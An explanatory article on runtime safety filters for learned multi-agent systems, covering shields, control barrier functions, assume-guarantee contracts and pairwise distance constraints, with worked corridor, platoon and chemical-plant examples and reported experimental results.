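# Runtime filters that limit the actions of any number of learned agents

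## What is a runtime filter, and when does it stay fixed as agents are added?

A runtime filter checks each action of a learned agent before it takes effect, and blocks or changes the action if it could lead to an unsafe state. A learned agent is a robot, vehicle or program whose actions come from a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and is learned through training rather than written by a programmer. Engineers add filters because training alone doesn't guarantee safety. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error against a reward, so the agent has to try actions to find out what they do. Designers can penalise the bad ones, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even a fully trained agent may choose an unsafe action.

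Filters for a single agent are now fairly well understood, but difficulties arise when the number of agents changes. A warehouse that runs two robots this year may run forty next year, and its operator would like to keep the same filter. A filter is fixed if its table, rule or network stays the same when agents join or leave.

A small example from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduces the vocabulary. Two robots, blue and orange, stand in a corridor of six cells. At each step, a robot can move one cell left or right, or stay. The state is the pair of cells they occupy, and an action is one of the three moves. The safety property, the condition that must always hold, is that the robots never share a cell or swap cells, since a swap would mean driving through each other. Each robot earns 10 points for reaching an end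 of the corridor and loses 1 for a collision.

That penalty does not prevent collisions while the robots learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised it step by step on larger maps, for robots that learned independently. Collisions still did not reliably disappear, and on two of the four maps the robots learned to stop pursuing their targets.

### The shield

A shield is a runtime filter that gives the allowed actions in each state. Engineers compute it from a model of the surroundings and a safety property. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware. In one example, a small circuit corrects a traffic-light controller's output whenever both roads would get a green light. The circuit works with any controller, however complicated, because engineers can build it without knowing how the controller works inside. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*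 (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to learned agents, where likewise nobody needs to analyse the neural network.

The computation treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, where the environment is everything the filter does not control. It assumes the environment will do the worst thing the model permits. In one variant of the corridor, only blue has a filter, and orange may do anything except leave cells 3 to 6. This variant has 24 states because blue can be in any of six cells and orange in any of four.

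The procedure starts by marking the four unsafe states, in which both robots occupy one cell. The first pass then marks every state from which orange can force a collision whatever blue does. The only one it finds has orange in cell 5 and blue in cell 6, against the end wall. If blue stays, orange drives into it, and if blue moves left, it meets orange or swaps with it. The second pass treats this state as unsafe too, and adds the two states with orange in cell 4 and blue to its right, because from there orange can push blue into the corner. The third pass adds the three states with orange in cell 3 and blue to its right. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the procedure stops. Fourteen states remain, all with blue to the left of orange. They form the winning region, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe for ever, whatever the environment does.

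The shield then allows exactly those actions that keep the system inside the winning region W:

allowed(s) = { a : every state that can follow action a in state s lies in W }

With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 5, blue may move left or stay. If orange is in cell 4, blue may only move left. Engineers can give the agent the list of allowed moves before it chooses, or let it choose freely and replace an unsafe choice with a fallback action already known to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues call the first method pre-shielding and the second post-shielding. The repeated marking takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, so it takes little computation for one agent with a modest model.

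The method's main strength is planning ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and can let in two litres a second. The game had 602 states. The shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres because six more litres could arrive before the valve may close again.

A filter that blocked everything would be safe, so designers also care about permissiveness, the number of safe actions a filter leaves available. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then bring about a violation. Continuous systems need an approximation first. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a tool for computing shields, divides the state space into a grid of cells and derives the most permissive shield for that grid. Where no action is perfectly safe, designers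 can limit the risk instead. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) computes the probability of a violation for each state and action once, before training, and at runtime removes the actions whose probability is above a chosen threshold. If no action falls below the threshold, it leaves the agent the least risky ones.

All of this depends on the model. Without the rule that orange stays in cells 3 to 6, the marking procedure marks all thirty collision-free states in five passes, because orange can trap blue against a wall. No shield for blue alone would then exist in that corridor. The rule that makes one possible is a behaviour assumption, a statement about what another agent will do. Alshiekh and colleagues build the same dependence into their game. If the real environment ever does something the model excludes, the agent wins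 the game, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

### The barrier function

The positions and speeds of real robots vary continuously, so engineers often use a barrier function instead, which is a function h of the state that is non-negative on a safe set. Suppose the blue robot drives along the corridor towards the parked orange robot, and h is the gap between them in metres minus 0.5. As long as h stays at zero or above, the robots are at least half a metre apart.

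Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to a theorem that Nagumo published in the 1940s. Under mild smoothness conditions, a system never leaves the set if h is not falling at the moment when it equals zero. A filter could wait for that moment and then take over. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, warn that such a switch can make a machine jitter at the edge of the safe set, when the policy keeps pushing outwards and the filter keeps pushing back. Forbidding h to fall anywhere would be worse, because blue could then never approach orange at all. The modern condition lies between the two:

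dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. (In the general version any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero may stand in place of γh.) The condition lets h fall quickly when there is plenty of it and slowly when there is little. A quantity that falls at exactly the permitted rate follows the curve h(0)·e^(−γt), which approaches zero and never crosses it. Since h can fall no faster than that, h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt) ≥ 0 at every later time. Ames and colleagues add a practical benefit: if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the set, the same condition drives it back.

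To turn the condition into a filter, one looks for the allowed action nearest to the proposed one:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suppose blue sets its speed v directly and γ is 1 per second. The gap shrinks at speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ h. The policy proposes 1 metre per second. At a gap of 2.5 metres, h is 2 and the proposal passes unchanged. At a gap of 0.9 metres, h is 0.4 and the filter cuts the speed to 0.4 metres per second, the closest value that satisfies the condition. When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does here, finding the closest allowed action is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve fast enough for real-time control. With a single condition and no limits on the action, a formula gives the answer directly. It calculates how far the proposed action misses the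 condition (0.6 at the 0.9-metre gap) and shifts the action just enough to satisfy it.

Finding h is the hard part, and Wang and colleagues stress that no general method exists. The gap alone works for a robot that can stop instantly, but a heavy vehicle with weak brakes needs an h that also depends on its speed, because at high speed it may be unable to avoid a collision even while still some distance away. A digital controller also acts in steps, so the condition becomes a lower bound on h at the next step, and the search for the nearest action then usually loses its convenient form. The example also assumes that orange is parked. If orange drives towards blue at speed w, blue's speed limit drops to h − w, which can require blue to reverse.

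### One shield for all agents together

A joint shield puts both robots under one filter that reads the states and actions of all agents together, so orange is no longer an opponent in the game. All thirty collision-free states in the corridor are then winning, because the pair (stay, stay) is always available. With blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, the shield blocks three of the nine joint actions: blue stays while orange moves left, blue moves right while orange stays, and the swap. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also designed their shield to change as few agents' actions as possible. If blue stays and orange tries to move left, the shield keeps orange in place, leaves blue's action unchanged, and penalizes only orange.

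Joint shields are attractive because they permit more joint actions than separate filters do. If each robot in those two cells had its own filter that assumed nothing about the other's next move, blue could only move left and orange could only move right. That leaves one joint action, while the joint shield leaves six. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. A joint shield allows the other three pairs. Separate filters allow only (0,0), because either agent's choice of 1 would be unsafe if the other also chose 1. They therefore block (1,0) even if the task rewards that pair most.

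The price is size. If each agent has 100 states and 5 actions, n agents have 100ⁿ joint states and 5ⁿ joint actions.

| Agents | Joint states | Joint actions | State–action pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 125 | 125 million |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | about 9.8 million | about 10²⁷ |

Published limits on shield computation differ widely. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports that traditional methods often fail beyond about 10⁴ states, a size that two such agents already reach. Könighofer and colleagues put the state of the art at billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their own software is limited to small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly. These figures come from different tools and problems, and designers can often shrink a model by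 leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. Three agents may therefore be feasible with care, but ten are infeasible on any of these figures. Faster hardware barely helps, because each further agent multiplies the table by 500, so a computer 500 times as fast could handle only one more agent.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ran into this problem early. They tested joint shields on four grid maps, with two robots that each had five actions and had to reach a target without colliding. The robots learned with CQ-learning, a method in which each agent ignores the other except where the two conflict. The table gives averages over ten evaluation episodes after 1,000 training episodes, across ten independent runs.

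| Map | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, joint shield | Steps, no shield | Steps, joint shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, joint shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.40 | 0.00 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 89.53 | 93.85 |
| Pentagon | 0.20 | 0.00 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 88.96 | 88.44 |
| MIT | 0.90 | 0.00 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 30.38 | 73.94 |
| SUNY | 0.30 | 0.00 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 84.78 | 88.44 |

The shield removed every collision, and on three of the four maps the robots also reached their targets in fewer steps and with higher rewards. On the Pentagon map they took about one step longer. The shield therefore hindered these agents little and sometimes helped them learn. But in 2021, using a desktop-class processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, the experimenters could not compute a joint shield for more than two agents on any of these maps. Better tools have since raised that limit, but the computation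 still grows exponentially with the number of agents. To get around this, the same team gave each region of the map its own "factored" shield, which agents join and leave as they move.

### Three tests for a fixed filter

A joint shield for two robots can't stay fixed when a third is added, even if its table is small. The table has one entry for each combination of two positions and no column for a third, so someone has to compute a new shield. Filters that do carry over to a new number of agents differ in what stays the same, and three tests distinguish them.

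1. Reuse: does the same table, rule or network run unchanged at the new number of agents?
2. Guarantee: does the proof of safety still hold at that number?
3. Cost: does the work of running the filter, counted per agent, stay below a fixed limit however many agents there are?

A filter can pass the reuse test and still fail the guarantee test. The shield for blue alone, which reads blue's cell and orange's cell, can fail this way when a third robot, green, is added. If green is in cell 2, blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, the shield runs exactly as before, since nothing in its table refers to green. It finds that moving left is the only allowed action and sends blue into green. Without the filter, blue and orange might both have stayed put. The proof behind the table was correct, but it covered a corridor with two robots. Bloem and colleagues achieved a different kind of independence.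 Their shield tolerates any change inside the design it guards, but an added agent changes that design's environment.

A filter can also become too slow as agents are added, even though its rule is unchanged and may still be correct. A robot that checks its distance to every other robot makes one check in a fleet of two and 999 in a fleet of a thousand. At some fleet size, the robot finishes its checks too late to stop an unsafe action.

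A filter that always orders every robot to stay in place passes all three tests. Robots that start in separate cells and never move never collide, however many there are, and the filter needs almost no computation. But none of the robots ever reaches a target. Filters should therefore also be judged on permissiveness, a measure of how much useful behaviour a filter blocks to pass the tests.

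## How can one small shield be copied to every agent?

A local shield uses only what one agent observes and restricts only that agent. Its table stays the same size as the fleet grows, so an engineer could in principle compute it once and copy it to every agent. But in the corridor, blue's unchanged shield sent blue into green because nothing required green to keep clear. Copies of a local shield can protect a whole fleet only if each copy can rely on certain behavior from the others.

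*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) presents a way to copy one small shield to every agent. Its main example is a platoon, a line of cars that follow one another along a road, numbered from back to front. The environment drives the front car, and a learned agent drives each of the others. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead, and the gap between them. Once a second it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds lie between −10 and 20 m/s, so cars can also reverse. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. If a gap reaches zero, both cars stop and no longer respond to their agents.

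### Why purely local shields often do not exist

To compute a shield for one agent, Brorholt and colleagues first reduce the full state to the part that this agent observes, a step called projection. A platoon of ten cars has ten speeds and nine gaps, and projection keeps three of these nineteen numbers. Many full states then look the same to the agent, so the definition of "safe" has to change. An observation counts as safe only if every full state behind it is safe:

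safe_i = { o : every state s that agent i observes as o satisfies φ_i }

where φ_i is the safety property assigned to agent i. A looser definition, which accepts an observation if at least one state behind it is safe, would fail in the earlier example where only the pair (1,1) is unsafe. Both shields would allow 1, because the other agent might have chosen 0.

Brorholt and colleagues proved that, under the strict definition, if every agent has a local shield and the shields together always leave at least one joint action, they keep the whole system safe without communication at runtime. However, the local shields often don't exist. Suppose each car only has to keep its distance from the car ahead. Car 2 can do that while it is able to drive, but car 1 may run into it from behind. Car 2 then stands still, and car 3 can reverse into it. Car 2 can't prevent this, so no shield exists for it,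 even if it can see the car behind.

### Promises in a fixed order

Human drivers deal with the same problem by trusting the driver behind them, and Brorholt and colleagues do likewise. They let car 2 assume that car 1 will never hit it, which is exactly what car 1's own shield ensures. Such a promise by one agent's filter, on which another agent's filter relies, is an assume-guarantee contract. The rule for n agents is:

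- agent 1 relies on nothing and guarantees φ₁
- agent 2 relies on φ₁ and guarantees φ₂
- agent i relies on φ₁, …, φ_(i−1) and guarantees φ_i

If every agent up to agent n has a shield of this kind, and the shields allow at least one joint action in every state, then all the properties hold together.

The computation for agent i takes the model of the whole system and deletes every move that would break an earlier agent's promise. It then projects what remains onto agent i's observations and solves the usual safety game on the result. The proof uses the fact that removing behaviour can't make a safe system unsafe. The earlier agents' actual shields remove at least the moves that the computation deleted, so agent i's shield remains correct when it runs alongside them.

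The order matters because circular reliance is unsound in general. For example, suppose blue is in cell 3 of the corridor, orange is in cell 5, cell 4 is empty, and both robots have the property "the robots never collide". If blue's shield may rely on orange's shield to uphold that property, the computation deletes every joint move that ends in a collision before it evaluates blue's choices. Moving right then appears harmless, so blue's shield allows it. By the same reasoning, orange's shield allows it to move left, and the robots collide in cell 4. Each shield is correct under its assumption, but neither prevents the collision because each relies on the other to do so. This can't happen in an ordered chain, because at least one agent's shield has to guarantee its property without relying on another shield.

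Someone still has to find the promises. Brorholt and colleagues call this an art and wrote theirs by hand, though natural choices were available in both case studies.

### The platoon's distance rule

The thresholds below show what such a shield allows. They were calculated by hand from the platoon's parameters, and Brorholt and colleagues do not report them. The calculation assumes that the follower and leader both drive at 10 m/s, and it ignores the upper limit of 200 metres.

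In the worst case, the leader keeps braking. Its speed falls by 2 m/s every second, and after ten seconds it is reversing at 10 m/s, the limit. The follower gets one free choice and then brakes for as long as it can. If it brakes from the start, the two speeds stay equal and the gap never changes, so braking is safe at any positive gap.

If the follower instead coasts for the first second, it covers 10 metres while the leader covers 9, so the gap shrinks by 1 metre. The follower is then 2 m/s faster, so it gains another 18 metres over the next nine seconds, while both brake. In the eleventh second the leader is already at its limit and the follower's velocity falls from −8 to −10 m/s, which closes the gap by one more metre, for a total of 20.

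If the follower accelerates first, the gap shrinks by 2 metres in that second, and the follower is then 4 m/s faster than the leader. The gap shrinks by another 36 metres over nine seconds at that difference, and by 3 metres and then 1 metre in the two seconds the follower needs to match the leader's final speed.

| Follower's first move | Gap lost in the first second | Gap lost afterwards | Gap required |
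|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | 0 m | any positive gap |
| Coast | 1 m | 19 m | more than 20 m |
| Accelerate | 2 m | 40 m | more than 42 m |

These numbers agree with a general formula. Let f and l be the follower's and leader's speeds, each plus 10, so that both are zero at the reversing limit. If both cars brake at 2 m/s² until they reach that limit, the follower travels f²/4 metres and the leader l²/4, measured relative to a point moving at the limit. A state therefore belongs to the winning region if the gap is positive and greater than (f² − l²)/4. After one second of coasting, f is 20 and l is 18, so the remaining gap must exceed 19 metres. The gap shrank by 1 metre during that second, so it must have exceeded 20 metres at the start. After one second of accelerating, f is 22, so the remaining gap must exceed 40 metres, and the 2 metres already lost raise the starting requirement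 to 42.

These thresholds work for every pair of adjacent cars in a longer chain. Every car, including the front one, can accelerate, coast or brake at 2 m/s², so car 1 faces the same worst case from car 2 as car 2 does from car 3. The required gap doesn't grow along the chain. A crashed car might stop more abruptly than the calculation allows, but this can't cause the first collision. Before then, every car drives normally, and the shield prevents a car from hitting one that drives normally. A chain of any length therefore has no collisions if all its gaps start in the winning region.

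A car that joins at the rear, at a safe gap, uses the same table and becomes the first agent in the order. The car that was last now relies on the new car not to hit it, but its own table does not need to change.

Reusing the shield depends on the cars being identical. A lorry that could brake at only 1 m/s² would need more than 100 metres behind a car at the same 10 m/s, even if it braked at once, so it would need its own table. A leader that brakes harder than the model allows would break the guarantee for the same reason. Brorholt and colleagues' theorem also needs an acyclic order, in which following who relies on whom never leads back to the same agent. Cars on a road have such an order because each car is responsible for the gap ahead of it. On a ring road, every car would have another behind it, so no car could come first and the theorem would not apply. A proof for a ring would have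 to order moments in time instead of cars, as the argument about the first collision does.

### What the copied shield costs

Brorholt and colleagues compared one local shield with a joint shield for the whole platoon. They first tried to compute a joint shield for three cars, two of them with agents, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 percent complete. At that rate it would have taken more than two weeks. They then cut the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, and the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute, compared with 3 seconds for the local one. For the full range of gaps, the local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they used it for all nine agents in a ten-car platoon.

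The difference comes from the number of states. If speeds change in steps of 2 m/s and gaps in whole metres, one link has about 51,000 combinations within the distance limits, while two links together have about 162 million. The local shield only ever uses the state of one link, so it passes all three tests for platoons of identical cars: the table stays the same, the proof holds at every length, and each car looks up three numbers a second however many cars there are. The experiments tested at most ten cars, so the only evidence for longer platoons is the proof.

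Their second case study tested a less regular arrangement. Ten chemical production units, each with a tank that must stay below 50 litres, pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. Every half second, an agent opens or closes its unit's three inflows, but it cannot control the outflow. It observes only its own tank and a shared clock. Units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty.

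Unit 9 can't keep itself from running empty, because its outside supplier delivers too little to cover the two flows that its consumer may draw. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that it won't run empty. Units 1 to 3 do this without relying on other units, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down the network. Each unit has either one or two outgoing pipes, so two shields were enough for all ten units, and computing them took less than a second. The number of shields depends on how many kinds of agent there are. An eleventh unit with one or two outgoing pipes could use an existing shield, provided its pipes didn't make units rely on each other in a circle. A unit with three outgoing pipes would need a new shield.

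### Shielded and unshielded learning

The promises also made training easier, because once no car can be hit from behind, an agent's experience depends only on the cars ahead. Brorholt and colleagues could therefore train the agents one at a time from front to back, keeping the policies of the cars ahead fixed, which they call cascading learning. In the platoon, an agent's penalty is the sum of the gaps it observes over 100 seconds, so following closely scores best.

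| Method | Platoon, total cost | Chemical plant, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded, agents trained one after another | 26,435 | 172 |
| Shielded, one policy for all agents | little better than random choice (71,871) | 292 |
| Unshielded MAPPO, best result | 16,854 | 291 |

The agents trained with MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents together, had no shield, only a penalty for each step in an unsafe state. The experimenters started with a penalty of 100 and doubled it until safety began to get worse, which gave 1,600 for the platoon. Most MAPPO policies still ended training with costs above 100,000, largely from these penalties, and a significant share of their test runs were unsafe, while shielded agents had no violations.

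The best MAPPO policy nevertheless beat the shielded agents in the platoon. Brorholt and colleagues found that its cars drove very close together despite the risk of a crash. Averaged over nine agents and 100 seconds, its score corresponds to a gap of about 19 metres, against 29 for the shielded cars. The cars usually don't crash, because the front car picks its acceleration at random and rarely brakes for long. Under the published probabilities, a front car at 10 m/s has about a 1 in 187,000 chance of braking ten times in a row. The shield keeps enough distance for that case every second. Whether the extra ten metres are worthwhile depends on how harmful a crash is, which can't be determined from a penalty chosen by trial and error.

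There was no such trade-off in the chemical plant, where the shielded agents achieved the lowest cost of all. The training order probably explains part of this result, because shielded agents under a single policy did no better than MAPPO.

### Splitting a joint shield

Like the separate filters in the corridor, the copied shield blocks actions that are safe only in combination. Suppose cars 1 and 2 are travelling at 10 m/s, five metres apart, with an open road ahead of car 2. A joint shield could let both coast, because it also controls what car 2 does next. The copied shield makes car 1 brake, because car 2 might brake to a stop. The same restriction applies at every link in the platoon.

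One remedy is to compute the joint shield first and then divide it among the agents. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives a procedure for this. For each state of the joint shield, the procedure picks one safe joint action and allows each agent its part of that action. It then goes through the remaining individual actions one by one, adding each only if every combination with the actions already allowed to the other agents is safe.

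The corridor shows how this works, again with blue in cell 3 and orange in cell 4, where the joint shield allows six joint actions and separate filters only one. Suppose the procedure starts from (stay, stay). It can add "left" for blue, but not "right", which would run into a stationary orange. For orange it rejects "left" and adds "right". Blue may now move left or stay, and orange may stay or move right, so four joint actions survive. Other starting points give other results:

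| Starting pair (blue, orange) | Blue may | Orange may | Joint actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | move left, stay | stay, move right | 4 |
| right, right | do anything | move right | 3 |
| left, left | move left | do anything | 3 |

In the last two rows, one robot has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way, and the other must accommodate whatever the first does. Their procedure chooses the starting pair arbitrarily, so it may miss the most permissive division.

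If a shield has memory, each agent must also be able to tell from its own observations which state the shield is in, without knowing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues describe agents that each control a valve and see only whether water flows through the other valves. A dry pipe may mean a closed valve, or an open one with no water flowing through it. If the joint shield's state depends on which of these occurred, the local copies cannot determine that state. The procedure therefore also rejects any action that would leave the next state unclear.

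The loss was small in their tests. For two robots with five moves each, on the four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, the joint shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the divided shield allowed 22.07. These averages cover every state of the shield, but the restrictions apply mainly where the robots are close together, so the loss is larger in a crowded corridor, as the example shows. Returns were similar under both shields on most maps. On the Pentagon map with fixed starting positions, they fell from 89.0 under the joint shield to 82.0 under the divided one, with a standard error of 5.8. No collisions occurred under either shield, whereas unshielded robots on the ISR map averaged 12.3 violations in 100 test episodes.

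In a second test the robots had momentum, so a shield had to make them slow down early. When they could see each other's position but not speed, and started from random positions, unshielded agents committed about 116 violations in 100 episodes. The shields prevented all of them by inferring speed from successive positions. Melcer and colleagues caution that they wrote several versions of the models behind such results, each with subtle but serious errors, before they had an accurate one.

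The shield uses only relative positions, so new maps need no new computation. One computation of about five minutes, plus less than 30 seconds for the division, covered all four maps. Each added robot, however, requires a new and much larger computation of the joint shield before the division can begin. The division itself takes time proportional to the size of the joint shield.

### Contracts that recover coordinated behaviour

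Dividing a joint shield recovers some joint actions but treats each state separately, and agents often need commitments that last across states. In one of the tasks that Adalat and colleagues tested, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety property requires that a runner in or beyond a door always has a way back until it reaches the goal. A local shield for the runner must assume that the holders may walk away, so it keeps the runner out of the doors and the task becomes impossible. If the holders commit to staying on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through.

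Adalat and colleagues write such promises as formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always p" or "p until q". A contract contains one formula per agent. A program first checks that the formulas together imply the shared safety property. It turns each formula into a small automaton that monitors whether the agent has broken its promise, and combines these automata with the model of the environment. It then searches the combined system for a winning region where, in every state, each agent has a set of allowed actions and any combination of choices from these sets keeps the system inside the region. These sets become the local shields.

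Agents can rely on one another in a circle here because the program checks the whole contract at once. In the earlier example with blue and orange, such a check would reject the pair of moves into cell 4. The agents also don't need to communicate at runtime, as long as each can work out its allowed actions from what it has observed.

*VACS* (2026), which builds shields for agents that reason together by exchanging messages, justifies circular reliance differently. Each shield relies on the other agents obeying theirs, and the proof proceeds round by round, like the argument that a platoon has no first collision. The guarantee covers only agents that act in lock-step.

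A program usually finds many valid contracts, which differ in how much useful behaviour they permit. Adalat and colleagues let the learning process choose among them. Between blocks of training episodes, a selection rule compares the rewards earned under each contract and favours those with higher rewards, while occasionally trying the others. The rule chooses only from contracts that have passed the check, so learning can't make the team unsafe.

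The tests covered six tasks, with three runs per setting. In three of the tasks, including the doors, no ordinary local shield can enforce the chosen safety property. In the other three, contracts raised rewards above those of ordinary local shields and closer to those of a shielded joint controller. But finding good contracts took a lot of searching. For the platoon, the program searched 12,001 candidates and certified 22. Only one of those contained promises stricter than the safety property, and none of the 16 certified contracts in the warehouse task did. The platoon was also far smaller than the earlier one, with three cars, speeds of at most 2 m/s and gaps below 20 metres.

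This method no longer copies one table to every agent. The combined system contains the state of the whole environment and one automaton for each agent, so adding an agent changes the system that the proof covers. Each new agent would need its own promise, and the full contract would have to be checked again. The default tasks had at most three learning agents. The platoon avoids this problem because its promises are ordered, so each link can be checked separately. Nobody has yet shown that contracts of this general kind can be checked in separate parts when agents must make promises to each other.

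Promises can also guide training without a filter. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2024) turns each component's contract into a reward and trains the components separately. It then combines the probabilities that each component keeps its contract into a lower bound for the whole system. This is weaker than a shield's guarantee, and such bounds tend to loosen as a team grows. For components that each fail 1 percent of the time, simply adding up the chances of failure gives a lower bound of 90 percent for ten components and zero for a hundred.

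### Agents that see only part of the scene

In the platoon, each agent sees everything that matters for its own promise. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) deals with agents that see too little to judge whether a move is safe. In the extreme case, two robots on a grid see nothing, so a shield that depends only on the current observation can't help. But if the starting position is known, a shield with memory can count steps and let each robot follow its part of a route agreed in advance.

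The method starts from a designer's plan, with branches and loops, that specifies which states the team may enter next. Software turns the plan into a machine that tracks the whole team. At each step, this machine finds the largest collection of action sets, one per agent, for which every combination of actions leads to a permitted state. The software then derives a version for each agent that needs less input. This version keeps a list of all situations that fit what the agent has seen so far, and allows only actions that are permitted in every one of them. If no such action exists, it reports a failure.

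Yang and Yoshida tested the shields on small grids with robots that chose at random among their allowed moves. The figures below are for 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles, using the more permissive of their two plans.

| Robots | How far each robot sees | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no shield | – | 0.727 | – | 0.273 |
| 2 | 2 cells | 0 | 0 | 0.929 |
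| 2 | 1 cell | 0 | 0 | 0.906 |
| 2 | nothing | 0 | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 3, no shield | – | 0.969 | – | 0.031 |
| 3 | 2 cells | 0 | 0.022 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 1 cell | 0 | 0.414 | 0.256 |

The shields prevented every collision, but they sometimes failed to find an action they could guarantee to be safe. A real robot would still have to do something in that situation, without the guarantee. The more cautious plan never failed, but it mostly kept the robots where they were. With two robots, at most 5.5 percent of its runs reached the targets.

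Adding a third robot that could see one cell raised the failure rate from zero to 41 percent, on a grid with only seven free cells. Better sight reduced the rate to about 2 percent. The three-robot team also needed new shields, because the software derives each local shield from a model of the full team. A fourth robot would change that model, so the designer would have to run the whole procedure again.

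## How do pairwise distance limits work among many agents?

Engineers can copy a barrier function for each pair of agents. Every agent then applies the same rule to each of its neighbours, so engineers don't have to recompute the filter when the team grows.

Suppose agents i and j, at positions p_i and p_j, must stay at least D metres apart. The barrier function that Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024), in *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, use for this is the squared distance minus D²:

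h = ‖p_i − p_j‖² − D²

The rate of change of h depends on both velocities, v_i and v_j, so the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh becomes:

2(p_i − p_j)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ −γh

The dot product counts only motion along the line between the agents. Neither agent can check this condition alone, because it contains the other's velocity. But the left side is a sum of one term for each agent, so the condition splits into two halves:

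- agent i: 2(p_i − p_j)·v_i ≥ −γh/2
- agent j: 2(p_j − p_i)·v_j ≥ −γh/2

If both agents obey their halves, the two halves add up to the original condition. Each agent therefore needs to know where the other is, but not what action it has chosen.

For example, suppose D is 1 metre, γ is 1 per second and the agents are 2 metres apart. Then h is 4 − 1 = 3. If agent i approaches at speed a, the left side of its constraint is −4a, which must be at least −1.5, so a can be at most 0.375 metres per second. If both agents approach at that speed, h falls by 3 per second, the maximum permitted rate. At any distance d, each agent's speed limit is γ(d² − D²)/(4d), which is 0.94 metres per second at 4 metres, 0.09 at 1.2 metres and zero at 1 metre.

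An equal split wastes some of this allowance. If agent j is parked, agent i could safely approach at 0.75 metres per second, but its filter still limits it to 0.375. Designers may choose any other shares that add up to one. The method goes back to the "safety barrier certificates" that Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt published in 2017. According to *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), those certificates divided each condition in proportion to the agents' acceleration limits, so an agent that can brake twice as hard as the other takes two thirds of it. Mestres and colleagues instead let robots adjust the shares during operation. Each robot uses messages from its neighbours to calculate a correction, which it adds to its part of the condition. The corrections cancel when the parts are added, so one robot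 can use allowance that the other doesn't need, and the pair stays safe.

### One constraint per neighbour

When a new agent arrives, each neighbour adds one constraint to its own quadratic program, and the rule stays the same. A central filter for the whole team would need a constraint for every pair, or 3 for three agents and 190 for twenty. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, timed such a filter at 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, which is a third of the time between control decisions.

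With split constraints, an agent can also ignore distant neighbours. If no agent can exceed 1 metre per second, the constraint in the example has no effect beyond about 4.24 metres, because it allows speeds above 1 metre per second at those distances. Fewer than 90 agents fit within that radius if they all stay a metre apart. This limits the work per agent, however large the fleet is.

The guarantee also carries over if agents can set their velocity directly because, as Gadipudi and colleagues point out, such agents can always stop. At zero velocity, the left side of each condition is zero, and the right side is never positive while the agents are far enough apart. Stopping therefore satisfies every condition, however many there are. Their proof also covers controllers that act in steps, provided that γ times the length of a step is at most 1. In the example, after both agents approach at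 full allowance for 0.1 seconds, they are 1.925 metres apart and h is 2.706, just above the required 2.7. The pairwise filter therefore passes all three tests for agents of this kind.

### Deadlock

However, the filter may bring agents to a standstill. Suppose blue and orange face each other in a narrow corridor, and each has to reach the other's end. Their speed limits shrink as they approach, until they have practically stopped 1 metre apart. Both policies keep proposing to drive forward, and the allowed action closest to that is to stay put, so the agents are deadlocked. Reversing would also be safe, but the filter doesn't take progress into account.

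Agents can also get stuck in open space. If three evenly spaced neighbours surround an agent at exactly the minimum distance, moving in any direction brings it closer to at least one of them. It can only wait for a neighbour to back away, which the neighbours' filters don't require.

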